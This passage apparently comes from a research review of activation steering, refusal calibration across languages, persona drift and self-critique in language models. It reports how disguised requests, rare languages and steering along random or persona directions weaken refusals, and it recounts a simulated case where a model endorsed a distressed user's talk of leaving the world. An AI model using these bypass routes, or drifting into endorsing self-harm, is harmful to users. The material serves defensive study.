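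CAST barely helped in these tests, leaving attack success at 58.0% on Qwen and 65.9% on Gemma. Its condition separates openly harmful prompts from ordinary ones, and a disguised request can look ordinary. The comparison somewhat favors AdaSteer because its developers tuned its steering strengths on a small set of disguised requests, although none of these appeared in the test. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

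### The same harm in another language

Even an undisguised harmful request can get past a model's refusals if it is written in a language that is rare in the training data. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* measured how much refusal weakens in such languages and tried to restore it. The team tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Ten languages, including English and Japanese, were high-resource (above 1%), seven were medium-resource, and six were low-resource (below 0.1%): Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts, mostly machine-translated from English.

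On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Gemma had the highest refusal rate in the low-resource group, at 70.3%, while Qwen fell to 28.8% and refused only 4.4% in Amharic. Refusal rates for harmless prompts stayed much lower, at 9.9% in the low-resource group, so the models were not simply refusing at random.

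The team then computed one harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in all 23. The direction separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance in all of them. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower, and the models needed stronger steering along the direction before refusals peaked.

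A detector can rank prompts perfectly within a language and still miss harmful ones if its threshold was set in another language. Suppose four harmless English prompts score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four harmful ones score 8, 9, 10 and 11. A threshold of 6, halfway between the groups, sorts them all correctly. In Swahili, the harmless prompts score 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the harmful ones score 4, 5, 6 and 7. Every harmful prompt still outscores every harmless one, so the AUROC for Swahili is 1. But only the prompt that scores 7 exceeds the English threshold, so the detector misses the other three harmful prompts.

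The developer can fix this with a few labelled Swahili prompts. If two harmful examples score 5 and 7 and two harmless ones score 0 and 2, the halfway point between the groups is 3.5, and using that as the threshold sorts all eight prompts correctly. Very small samples can mislead, though. With one harmful example at 7 and one harmless example at 3, the threshold would be 5 and would still miss two harmful prompts.

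### A gate calibrated on a few examples

The team's method, which they call a latent gate, works on this principle but uses ten directions instead of one. It finds the ten directions that best summarise the harmfulness directions of the high-resource languages, and fits a logistic classifier to each prompt's scores along them. The threshold comes from the training examples, which can include a few from the target language. The gate then changes the activation h in one of two ways:

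- If the classifier labels the prompt harmful, h becomes h + λv.
- If it labels the prompt harmless, h becomes h − v(v·h), which reduces the score along v to zero.

Here v is the single harmfulness direction, scaled to length 1. The strength λ is the upper quartile of the harmful scores in high-resource languages minus the lower quartile of the harmless ones. In the invented example, this is 10.25 − 1.75 = 8.5. Steering raises the score of a harmful Swahili prompt from 4 to 12.5, which is higher than the score of any harmful English prompt. It also adds 8.5 to the score of a harmless prompt that the gate mislabels as harmful, so a score of 3 becomes 11.5 and the model will probably refuse.

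The study's main measure is selectivity, the percentage of harmful prompts refused minus the percentage of harmless prompts refused. The team gave all three steering methods the same high-resource data plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language. Averaged over the three models and six low-resource languages, the results were:

| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
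|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |
| Calibrated gate | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |

CAST was no more selective than no steering, since it added about as many refusals of harmless prompts as of harmful ones. The gate had a net fix rate of about 42% and a net break rate of about 3%. AdaSteer's selectivity of 6.8 understates what the method can do. With its own released training data, its selectivity averages about 29, which is still below the figure for no steering.

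The examples from the target language mattered most for Llama. With only high-resource data, the gate lowered Llama's selectivity from 26.6 to 19.0, and adding the 64 examples raised it to 41.5. Without them, Qwen still improved from 15.3 to 38.6 and Gemma from 60.1 to 75.6, and both gained about 4 more points with them. A developer could not know in advance whether a model would respond like Llama or like the other two, so they would need some labelled prompts in each language to check.

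### Prompts that stayed unrefused

Even with gated steering, the models failed to refuse about a third of harmful prompts. In some cases, the gate mislabelled the prompt as harmless. In others, it labelled the prompt correctly and steered the model, but the model answered anyway. This second kind made up only 6% of the failures for Gemma, but half for Llama and 68% for Qwen. In Amharic, the gate flagged 83.6% of the harmful prompts, but Qwen refused fewer than half of those.

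A better threshold cannot fix these cases. In a further test on harmful prompts in Indonesian and three related regional languages, Qwen refused 71.5% and Llama 62.4% even when every prompt was steered. Steering only the prompts flagged by the gate came within four percentage points of both rates. On prompts about locally sensitive subjects, Llama still did not refuse half of those that were correctly flagged and steered.

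However, models did not always give a harmful answer when they failed to refuse a prompt. GPT-4o-mini, which judged the responses, was instructed to count garbled or irrelevant text as a non-refusal, and weak models often produce such text in rare languages. In an audit of 600 responses, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with human annotators on 45, and in 32 of those it labeled the response a refusal when the annotators did not. The reported refusal rates are therefore probably somewhat too high, and the share of harmful answers is unknown.

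The study also reports that steering left accuracy on exam questions unchanged in four of the languages. This is weak evidence that steering preserves ability, because accuracy before steering was only 23% to 35% on questions with four options, where guessing gets 25%. The harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, which are easier to tell from harmful ones than harmless requests that sound dangerous.

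The title's distinction between action and representation is not entirely clean, because a lower harmfulness score is itself a change in the representation. A model that represents harm weakly might reasonably be said to recognise it less well. The practical claim still holds up, since a direction learned from other languages, plus a few dozen examples, recovered many refusals without changing the weights. This would have been impossible if the model lacked the information.

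### Limiting drift from the assistant persona

A model can give harmful answers even when nobody has made a harmful request. Over a long conversation, it can slip from its usual manner into that of a mystic or a devoted companion, and start to encourage things it would normally question. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that tracks this drift. They had models play 275 roles, such as a consultant or a ghost, and averaged the activations for each. The assistant axis is the average for the model's default behavior minus the average over all the roles.

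In conversations with simulated users, models stayed near the assistant end of the axis while they helped with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the model's own nature. Models that were further from the assistant end in one turn were more likely to answer a harmful question in the next, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. However, the axis does not measure harmfulness itself. Angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon persona gives more harmful answers.

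Activation capping keeps the score along this axis from falling too low. At each chosen layer it changes the activation h to

h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest score allowed. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and τ is 5. An activation of (2, 1) scores 2, which is 3 below the limit, so capping adds 3v and gives (3.8, 3.4), which scores exactly 5. An activation that already scores 6 stays as it is. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of scores in a large sample of role-played and ordinary answers, which is close to the average for the default assistant. They applied it at 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen3-32B and at 16 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

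On 1,100 harmful requests disguised as role-play, capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, such requests drew harmful answers between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. A 60% cut from 80% would still leave about a third of the answers harmful. The team picked the layers and the limit using these same tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new ones.

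In one conversation, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama-3.3-70B and eventually spoke of leaving the world behind, and the model endorsed the idea. When the team replayed the same messages with capping, the model identified signs of serious emotional distress and suggested contact with other people. Capping adds no knowledge about suicide risk, so the model was evidently already able to recognise the danger when it endorsed the idea. This is evidence of a knowing-doing gap, but it comes from one conversation with a simulated user, and neither model tested was a frontier model or used its reasoning mode.

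Capping also has the calibration problem that the low-resource study found. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) measured where Qwen3-32B's ordinary answers fall along the English axis in 31 languages. On average, only the English answers scored above the English limit. Capping would therefore shift a typical ordinary answer in the other 30 languages, most of all in those with the least training data. The paper didn't measure how this would affect the answers.

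Yoo and colleagues tested plain steering on disguised requests in nine languages. A strong push toward the assistant end of the axis lowered the rate of clearly harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%. Using each language's own axis instead of the English one made little difference. Its advantage was statistically significant at only one steering strength, where it was 1.8 percentage points. When capping a multilingual assistant, finding the right limit for each language may therefore matter more than finding a new direction for each.

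## How many errors does intervening on internal signals fix, and how many does it cause?

Interventions on internal signals usually fix a minority of a model's errors and often cause nearly as many new ones. The most detailed count comes from a study of medical triage, in which the best of four methods fixed 19 of 79 missed hazards but lost 4 of 65 correct detections. A plain written instruction often changes behavior more than standard steering does.

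### Four attempts to fix missed hazards

*Interpretability without actionability* tested two models on triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care) using 400 short cases. Physicians had labelled 144 of them as hazards, such as a drug interaction or a child's overdose, and 256 as harmless. The models wrote a free-text recommendation for each case, and a program counted a hazard as detected if the text contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

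Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, detected 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45.1%. A linear probe on the same model's activations distinguished hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The other model, Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, detected 51 hazards.

The team tried four ways to turn misses into detections. The table gives the best result for each and, where the team reported it, the effect of a random edit of the same kind. The figures for concept editing cover only the physician-written cases.

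| Method | Misses fixed | Detections lost | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept editing (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 fixed, 29 lost |
| Sparse autoencoder features (Qwen) | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 fixed, 0 lost |
| Activation patching, strength 5 (Qwen) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | none reported |
| Steering at the probe's best layer, strength 10 (Qwen) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | at strength 5: 3 fixed, 9 lost |

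**Concept editing.** Steerling-8B gives each concept a score between 0 and 1, which an operator can overwrite. For each case, the team overwrote the scores of the 20 concepts most associated with that type of hazard. Oddly, the setting they report as best switched those concepts off. The team attributes the failure to how little information the concept scores carry. Over all concepts, 99.92% of scores were below 0.01, and the edited concepts averaged 0.053 in detected hazards and 0.051 in missed ones.

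That explains why hazard concepts worked no better than random ones, but not why so many answers changed. The baseline answers involved random sampling, so rerunning the model could have changed many of them. If every answer were redrawn at the original detection rate of 36%, about 36% of misses would become detections and 64% of detections would become misses. Editing random concepts came close to those rates, turning 31% of misses into detections and 62% of detections into misses.

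The team trained a sparse autoencoder on Qwen's middle layer and found 3,695 features associated with hazards. They fixed the top 20 at the average level they had in detected hazards. This changed no detections, even at double that level. They suggest that later layers compensated for the edit, since information in the residual stream can bypass any single layer. But an exact zero is suspicious, because a small random push in another of the study's experiments flipped 14 of the same 144 cases, and an edit that never reached the model would also have changed nothing.

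For **activation patching**, the team added a vector to the last token's activation at layer 22. The vector was the average activation for detected hazards minus the average for missed ones. At strength 1, this corrected 6 missed hazards but made the model miss 6 it had previously detected. At strength 5, it corrected 16 and lost 5. The team chose layer 22 using the logit lens, which converts a layer's activation into a ranking of possible next tokens. Words such as "911" never ranked near the top. Even for detected hazards, their average rank at the last layer was 13,380 out of about 152,000. The team concludes that the model spreads its hazard information over many dimensions, so one direction captures only part of it. The low ranks are weak evidence for this, since a written recommendation seldom begins with "911".

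**Steering at the probe's best layer** uses the same formula as activation patching, but one layer later, so the two methods are nearly the same. At strength 1, it fixed 5 misses and lost 5 correct detections, while a random direction fixed 7 and lost 7. It showed an advantage only at higher strength. At strength 10, sensitivity rose from 45.1% to 55.6%, but 60 of the 79 misses remained. The team's explanation is that the decision to raise an alarm depends on several independent factors, which a single vector cannot capture.

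The result at strength 10 is probably somewhat optimistic. The team built the vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, and they ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at that strength. They also do not report how often the steered model flagged harmless cases, although steering toward "detected" could easily increase false alarms.

The method's usefulness could depend on those false alarms. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages, of which 60 describe hazards. At the measured rates, steering would catch about 8 hazards that the model had missed, but would cause it to miss about 2 that it had caught. Each percentage point that steering added to the false-alarm rate would mean about 9 more false alarms.

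### How large was the gap to begin with?

The study reports a 53-point gap between the model's internal knowledge and its output, calculated by subtracting a sensitivity of 45.1% from an AUROC of 98.2%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because sensitivity depends on how readily a model flags a case, while AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks cases. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96.3% of cases correctly, and the model's answers were correct in 70.3%, a gap of 26 points.

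The program that checked the answers also counted many adequate ones as misses. The prompt addressed a care coordinator, so the model often wrote something like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which was not on the program's list of phrases. With a refined list, Qwen's sensitivity rose to 72.9%, so about 40 of the 79 "misses" were adequate answers that were worded differently.

The team argues that the phrase list affected steered and unsteered answers equally, so it does not bias the counts of fixes and losses. But they also used the list to decide which hazards counted as missed when they built the steering vectors. The vectors may therefore partly represent a difference in phrasing, and in some of the 19 fixes the model may have given the same advice in words that matched the list.

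The probe's score could also partly reflect the source of each case rather than whether it was a hazard. A physician wrote half the cases for the study, and 66% of those were hazards. The other half were real patient messages, and only 6% of those were hazards. A detector that only told the two sources apart would have an AUROC of about 0.83. It would correctly order the 67% of hazard-harmless pairs in which the hazard is physician-written and the harmless case is a real message, plus, by chance, half of the 30% in which both cases come from the same source.

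The paper reports probe results only for all 400 cases together, so they don't show how well the probe finds hazards within either source. The probe also scored 0.964 at the earliest layer, where the model has done very little processing. Because the probe averaged activations over every token in the message, its input at that layer mostly reflects which words the message contains. Qwen probably recognises some hazards that it fails to act on, but 53 points is far too high an estimate, and the study cannot provide a reliable one.

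### When the fixes and breaks cancel out

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, ran a larger experiment with a better test of whether the model could have answered correctly. It used medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B got right in at least six of ten attempts but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning, an error Liu calls overthinking. Because the model could already reach the right answer, steering did not need to supply a missing fact.

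Liu tried 29 steering setups on a test set of 1,273 questions, varying the vector, the layers and the strength. None reliably improved accuracy. Steering every answer along the general direction from incorrect to correct lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. Liu also reran some of the setups and compared the full answers. Steering had changed between 38% and 56% of them, so the vectors did affect the answers but did not selectively fix errors.

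Removing the overthinking direction from the activations fixed 131 answers and broke 177, whereas removing random directions made almost no difference on average. The best result came from a small neural network trained to make more complex edits to the activations than adding a vector. It fixed 140 answers and broke 104, a gain of 2.8 points. The model was right about two thirds of the time before the edits, so the network fixed roughly a third of the wrong answers and broke about 12% of the right ones. By the break-even rule, an edit with those rates would lower the accuracy of any model that was already right more than about three quarters of the time.

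Liu's explanation is that the overthinking direction overlaps heavily with directions the model needs to reason through the question, so steering along it disrupts the reasoning as well as the error. Only about 12% of the direction was specific to overthinking. The refusal direction was almost entirely separate from the error directions, and the same code steered refusals successfully. This would help explain why steering works better for refusal than for accuracy. But the comparison covers only two directions, and the overthinking probe was weak. It distinguished overthinking errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind.

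A probe was more useful when Liu did not intervene on the model's computation. In best-of-n sampling, the model generates n answers and a scorer picks one. With ten answers, which take ten times the computation, using a probe for correctness as the scorer raised accuracy by 5.3 points. A majority vote among the ten raised it by 7.4 points without using activations. A probe can also be used to withhold answers it rates as unreliable. Withholding 40% of answers raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points, to 72.3%, but left many questions unanswered.

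In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with up to 7 billion parameters on trivia questions. They shifted each model's activations along a hallucination direction in one layer, just before the answer began, at six strengths. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected a single wrong answer. The models probably did not know many of the answers, and changing the activations at one token is a weak intervention. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe also detected errors less well than the probability the model assigned to its own words (AUROC 0.67 compared with 0.75), though the probe has the advantage of working before the model has written anything.

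Steering can repair some errors when the needed information is in the prompt. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) tested whether models could use links between items stated in the prompt. It studied Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training. At two model sizes, probe-guided steering had a negligible benefit early in training and a larger one later. On errors from late in training, however, the paper found no evidence that a decoder using the model's internal state did better than one using its scores for the candidate answers. The useful information may therefore have already been available in the output.

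### Repairing a planted error

Even a nearly perfect detector may not distinguish the errors that matter from those that don't. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models arithmetic problems with two to four steps and planted a wrong answer to one of the earlier steps. For example, a problem might ask for the price of four boxes at £6 each after a 25% discount. If the conversation gives the full price as £25 instead of £24, a model that uses that figure will answer £18.75 instead of £18.

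Across five model setups with 3 to 8 billion parameters, probes detected planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98. They still scored above 0.91 on kinds of error left out of their training, so they were not just memorising what each kind looks like. But Goel and colleagues found that the same probes could not predict which planted errors would turn a correct final answer into a wrong one. The AUROC for that was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than chance. Asking the models how confident they were did not help either, because they gave almost only the highest and lowest ratings and were wrong about equally often with both.

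One reason is that the probe gives a high score whenever the context contains an error, whether or not the model later recovers. Another is that the models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems with no planted error, so most of their failures had other causes.

Goel and colleagues then used the probe as an alarm. When it went off, they tried one of three responses:

- **Reprompting** adds an instruction to recheck the work.
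- **Replacing the earlier step** discards the previous answer and has the model generate it again.
- **Branching** generates several versions of the next step and keeps the one that the probe rates least like an error.

On 65 problems with planted errors, Qwen2.5-3B gave these results:

| Response | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompting | 0 | 0 | 0 |
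| Replacing the earlier step | 21 | 16 | 5 |
| Branching | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Replacement had the larger net gain, but Goel and colleagues prefer branching because it broke so few right answers. Replacement rescued 17 more answers than branching and broke 15 more, so it is better only if breaking a right answer does less than about 1.13 times as much harm as a rescue does good. In medicine or finance, where users may already have acted on the right answer, the harm could easily exceed that.

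On Llama-3.1-8B, branching fixed four answers and broke none, which is too few cases to show that it is safe. It also took about ten times as much computation to generate an answer. Replacement worked best when the planted error was a wrong unit, fixing seven answers and breaking one. When the error was a wrong percentage, it fixed two and broke four. Each of these groups contains only 9 to 16 problems. A system could choose its response by type of error, but it would need a classifier to identify the type.

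Replacing the earlier step also tests whether the planted error was the main problem. After the model regenerated that step, the probe detected an error on only 32% to 39% of problems, down from nearly all, but the final answers did not improve to match. The model could evidently still get a problem wrong without the error that the probe had detected.

### Steering compared with an instruction

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with a written instruction on 500 concepts per task, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The goal was to make Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters work a given concept into answers to unrelated requests. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for use of the concept (c), relevance to the request (r) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

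score = 3 / (1/c + 1/r + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the score zero. A method therefore can't score well by repeatedly mentioning bridges while ignoring the question.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in existing text. Averaged over both models, some of the results were:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score (0 to 2) |
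|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves memory and compute by training only small additions to the model's weights. ReFT-r1 is a steering vector trained both to detect a concept and to make the model produce it.

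The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, as with truthfulness directions. A classifier that only counted words reached a detection AUROC of 0.914, so good detection can come largely from vocabulary, as may have happened in the triage study. Instructions worked much better on the larger model than on the smaller one (a score of about 1.07 versus 0.71), while simple steering improved little with size.

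Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark underrated sparse autoencoders. Their supervised procedure for selecting and labelling features brought sparse autoencoders close to the LoRA result. But LoRA scored well below a written instruction, so their correction does not change the main comparison.

A stronger challenge comes from Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*. They ran the same answer through a model with and without an instruction in the prompt, and subtracted one set of activations from the other to see what the instruction had changed. It changed some tokens a lot and others hardly at all, whereas ordinary steering applies the same push to each. They therefore trained a method that sets the strength for each token from its activation h:

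h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

Here z is the steering vector, α is the overall strength, and w and b determine how much each token is steered. These values were trained at every layer so that the steered activations matched those produced by the instruction.

On part of AxBench, this steering method scored 1.120 with Gemma-2-9B, slightly above the 1.075 for an instruction. With the 2-billion-parameter model it scored 0.871, compared with 0.731 for an instruction, but its answers were noticeably less relevant. In a test of formatting requests, such as writing a set number of sections, Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of the requests when they were given as written instructions and at most 71.9% with steering alone, partly because a fixed vector for "sections" cannot specify how many. Using both worked best, at 93.1%, so steering may be more useful as a supplement to instructions than as a replacement.

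Another way to strengthen an instruction is to increase the attention the model gives it. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare et al., 2025) adds a constant B to the attention scores of the instruction's tokens. This multiplies their weight by e^B before the model rescales all weights to add up to 1. If the instruction receives 10% of the attention and the multiplier is 9, its share becomes 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9), or 50%.

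They compared this with five activation steering methods on Llama-3-8B. The table shows success rates for four of their task groups, using whichever steering method did best in each group:

| Tasks | No intervention | Instruction | Best steering | Boosted attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI persona | 16.0% | 86.0% | 58.5% | 92.5% |
| Emotion | 4.3% | 69.3% | 52.7% | 88.0% |
| Toxicity | 5.0% | 64.0% | 48.0% | 62.0% |
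| Question answering | 59.0% | 62.5% | 59.0% | 62.5% |

The instruction beat the best steering method in all four groups, although the difference in question answering was within the margin of error. Boosting attention increased the instruction's effect for personas and emotions but not for the other two groups.

These benchmarks mostly test whether a method can give an answer a certain topic, tone or format. They are less informative about cases where the model ignores a suitable instruction it already has, as when a disguised request gets past its safety training. In those cases, steering can change the model's behavior where another sentence in the prompt may not. A fair test of any correction method should still compare it with telling the model to check for the problem.

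### Side effects on ability and safety

Strong steering damages answers in ways that a count of fixes may not include. In the AxBench tests, stronger steering always made answers less relevant to the request. Guardieiro and colleagues steered a model toward sadness and asked it to define art. At moderate strength, it gave a fluent, gloomy answer. When the strength was 50% higher, it repeated phrases about loss and grief without answering. Steering can also reduce accuracy beyond the original subject. When Liu repeated the steering experiment on science and mathematics questions, steering every answer toward "correct" lowered accuracy by 7 points.

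Steering that has nothing to do with safety can also weaken a model's refusals. In one group of tasks, Guardieiro and colleagues measured how often an intervention made the model answer harmful requests. The model answered almost none without intervention, but more than four fifths when steered in a random direction at a strength tuned to elicit answers. Refusal evidently depends on activations staying near their normal range, and a large enough shift in almost any direction may disrupt it.

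Ordinary uses of steering carry a similar risk. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six open models toward traits such as openness or agreeing with the user, then tested them with disguised harmful requests. Some vectors made the models much easier to exploit, others made them more resistant, and the trait's name was a poor guide to which would happen. In five of the six models, the effect closely followed the angle between the steering vector and the refusal direction. Steering weakened refusal when the vector pointed partly away from that direction and strengthened it when the vector pointed partly toward it. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that even steering a model to produce output in JSON, a standard data format, made harmful answers more likely.

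The overlap with refusal suggests a partial remedy, which is to remove the part of the steering vector that lies along the refusal direction. If r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected vector is

v′ = v − (v·r) r

Suppose r is (0, 1) and a vector for a friendlier tone is (3, −1). The −1 pushes against refusal, so the formula removes it, leaving (3, 0). In tests by Li, Fastowski and colleagues, this removal consistently reduced the effect on safety. It cannot prevent disruption from too large a push, so a developer who steers a model for any purpose needs to retest its refusals afterwards.

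## Does a model improve its answer when asked to criticise and revise it?

Self-critique helps mainly when a model can check an answer more reliably than it can write one. On reasoning questions, models from 2023 often changed right answers to wrong ones and ended up less accurate. Newer models make this mistake less often, but the strongest ones gain little from self-critique, perhaps because they already check their work before they answer.

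### Draft, critique, revise

The best-known version of the procedure comes from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*. One model does all the work, in three steps:

draft = M(task)

critique = M(task, draft)

revision = M(task, draft, critique)

M is the model, and the brackets list the text it receives and an instruction for that step. The revision then becomes the next draft. The cycle stops when the model finds nothing more to fix, or after four rounds. Earlier drafts and critiques stay in the prompt so the model can avoid repeating a mistake.

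In one example, the task is to write a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to N. The draft adds them one at a time. The model then criticises the draft as slow, suggests the formula N(N + 1)/2, and uses it in the revision. For N = 100, this replaces about a hundred additions with one short calculation, 100 × 101 / 2 = 5,050.

GPT-4 improved most on tasks with many requirements or no single right answer. When it had to write a sentence that included up to 30 given concepts, its score rose from 15% to 45%. In a dialogue task, judges preferred the revised reply to the first draft in 74.6% of comparisons. Accuracy on maths problems hardly changed, rising from 92.9% to 93.1%.

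ChatGPT's maths results suggest why. It solved 74.8% of the problems on the first attempt, but in 94% of its critiques it wrote that everything looked good. It therefore questioned at most 6% of its answers, although about 25% were wrong. The gain exceeded 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

### Revised answers as training data

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had already used a similar loop to produce training data in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which often complied with harmful requests. In their example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The team then tells the model to identify anything harmful in its answer, and it writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Told to remove the harmful content, it writes a new answer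 that advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble.

Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision on each of about 183,000 prompts, drawing one of 16 written principles at random for each round. They then fine-tuned a model on all the revisions, each paired with the original request but without the steps in between, and mixed in ordinary helpful answers. The new model gives the safer answer without a critique step. They did not show it the principles, whereas deliberative alignment teaches a model the rules themselves. In a second phase, they used reinforcement learning, with a model comparing pairs of answers against the principles.

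A separate model trained on human preferences scored the revisions. Harmlessness scores rose with every round of revision, while helpfulness scores fell. The first revision removed most of the harmful content. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did almost as well when told to revise without writing one. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the instruction to remove harmful content, with the critique adding little.

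### Accuracy without outside feedback

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) make the main case against self-critique in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They tested intrinsic self-correction on grade-school maths and multiple-choice questions about common sense. They also repeated the procedure from earlier studies, which used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. The table gives accuracy with up to two rounds of revision.

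| Model and test | First answer | Revised without feedback | Revised only if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| Llama-2 70B, maths | 62.0% | 36.5% | not reported |
| Llama-2 70B, common sense | 64.0% | 36.5% | not reported |

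The last column explains the earlier successes. The model tried again only if its first answer was wrong. This made the break rate zero, so accuracy could not fall.

Even random guessing would look like self-correction under this rule. The common-sense questions have five options, and GPT-3.5 initially got 24.2% of them wrong. Picking one of the other four options at random would fix a quarter of those errors, adding about 6 points. A second guess among the remaining three would add about 6 more. Accuracy would then be 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached after revising its answers.

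When GPT-3.5 revised its maths answers without access to the correct ones, it changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right. Revision did more harm on common-sense questions, because the wrong options often seem relevant and an instruction to find problems can push the model toward one of them. GPT-4 kept its first answer more often. Its maths accuracy still fell by 6.5 points, but each of its tests used only 200 questions, so that fall amounts to 13 questions.

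Huang and colleagues raised two further objections. One is that a single round of critique and revision takes three calls to the model, as many as a majority vote among three independent answers. With a slightly older version of GPT-3.5, such a vote raised maths accuracy from 76.7% to 82.5%, and a vote among nine answers raised it to 88.2%. A debate among several copies of the model reached only 83.0% with nine responses.

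The other objection is that some earlier studies started from a poor first instruction. One task in *Self-Refine* was to write a sentence from a list of up to 30 concepts, but the original prompt did not clearly say that the sentence had to include all of them. The critique step did, and ChatGPT's score rose from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement at the start, GPT-3.5 scored 81.8% on its first draft and 75.1% after critique and revision.

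### Tasks that are easier to check than to answer

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the field and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves on general tasks. Models could usually revise well when given a good critique, but they could seldom write one about their own work. (A probe on the activations can sometimes judge an answer better than the model's written verdict does.) Revision worked when an outside tool supplied the feedback, for example by running a program and reporting its errors. It also worked after developers fine-tuned the model for it, often on more than 100,000 examples.

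Prompting alone did work on a few tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York may include some people born elsewhere. It can then check each name separately by answering the simpler question of where that person was born.

Harm may also be easier to check than reasoning. Huang and colleagues note that models can judge whether an answer is inappropriate, even if they struggle to find errors in their own reasoning. If a model has written instructions for breaking into a network, the evidence of harm is in the text, but to check a plausible calculation it has to redo the work.

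Kamoi and colleagues object that *Constitutional AI* did not fairly test whether a model can improve its own answers, because the model was not told to avoid harm when it wrote its first drafts. A better test would compare the revisions with first drafts written under that instruction. The objection is fair if the question is whether a model can correct its best work, but it is weaker if the method is used to produce training data, since only the quality of the final answers matters then.

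The gains on harm and bias may also be shallow. Guangliang Liu, Haitao Mao and their co-authors argued in 2024 that moral self-correction is a shortcut to more acceptable wording and does little to reduce the immorality in a model's internal states. If so, the improvement may be enough for someone who only reads the answer, but there is less reason to expect it when a request takes a different form.

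### Neutral instructions and low temperature

Some of the losses that Huang and colleagues reported came from the wording of their prompts. In an example from *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024), a model is asked where one would find a snake in tall grass and correctly chooses "field". When told to find problems with this answer and improve it, the model reasons that snakes also live in forests and switches to "tropical forest". It keeps "field" if the prompt only tells it to verify whether the answer is the most appropriate one.

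They compared the two styles of instruction on six sets of questions. These are the averages:

| Model | First answer | Told to find problems | Neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4 | 89.1% | 80.5% | 89.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 62.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | 56.0% | 56.1% |

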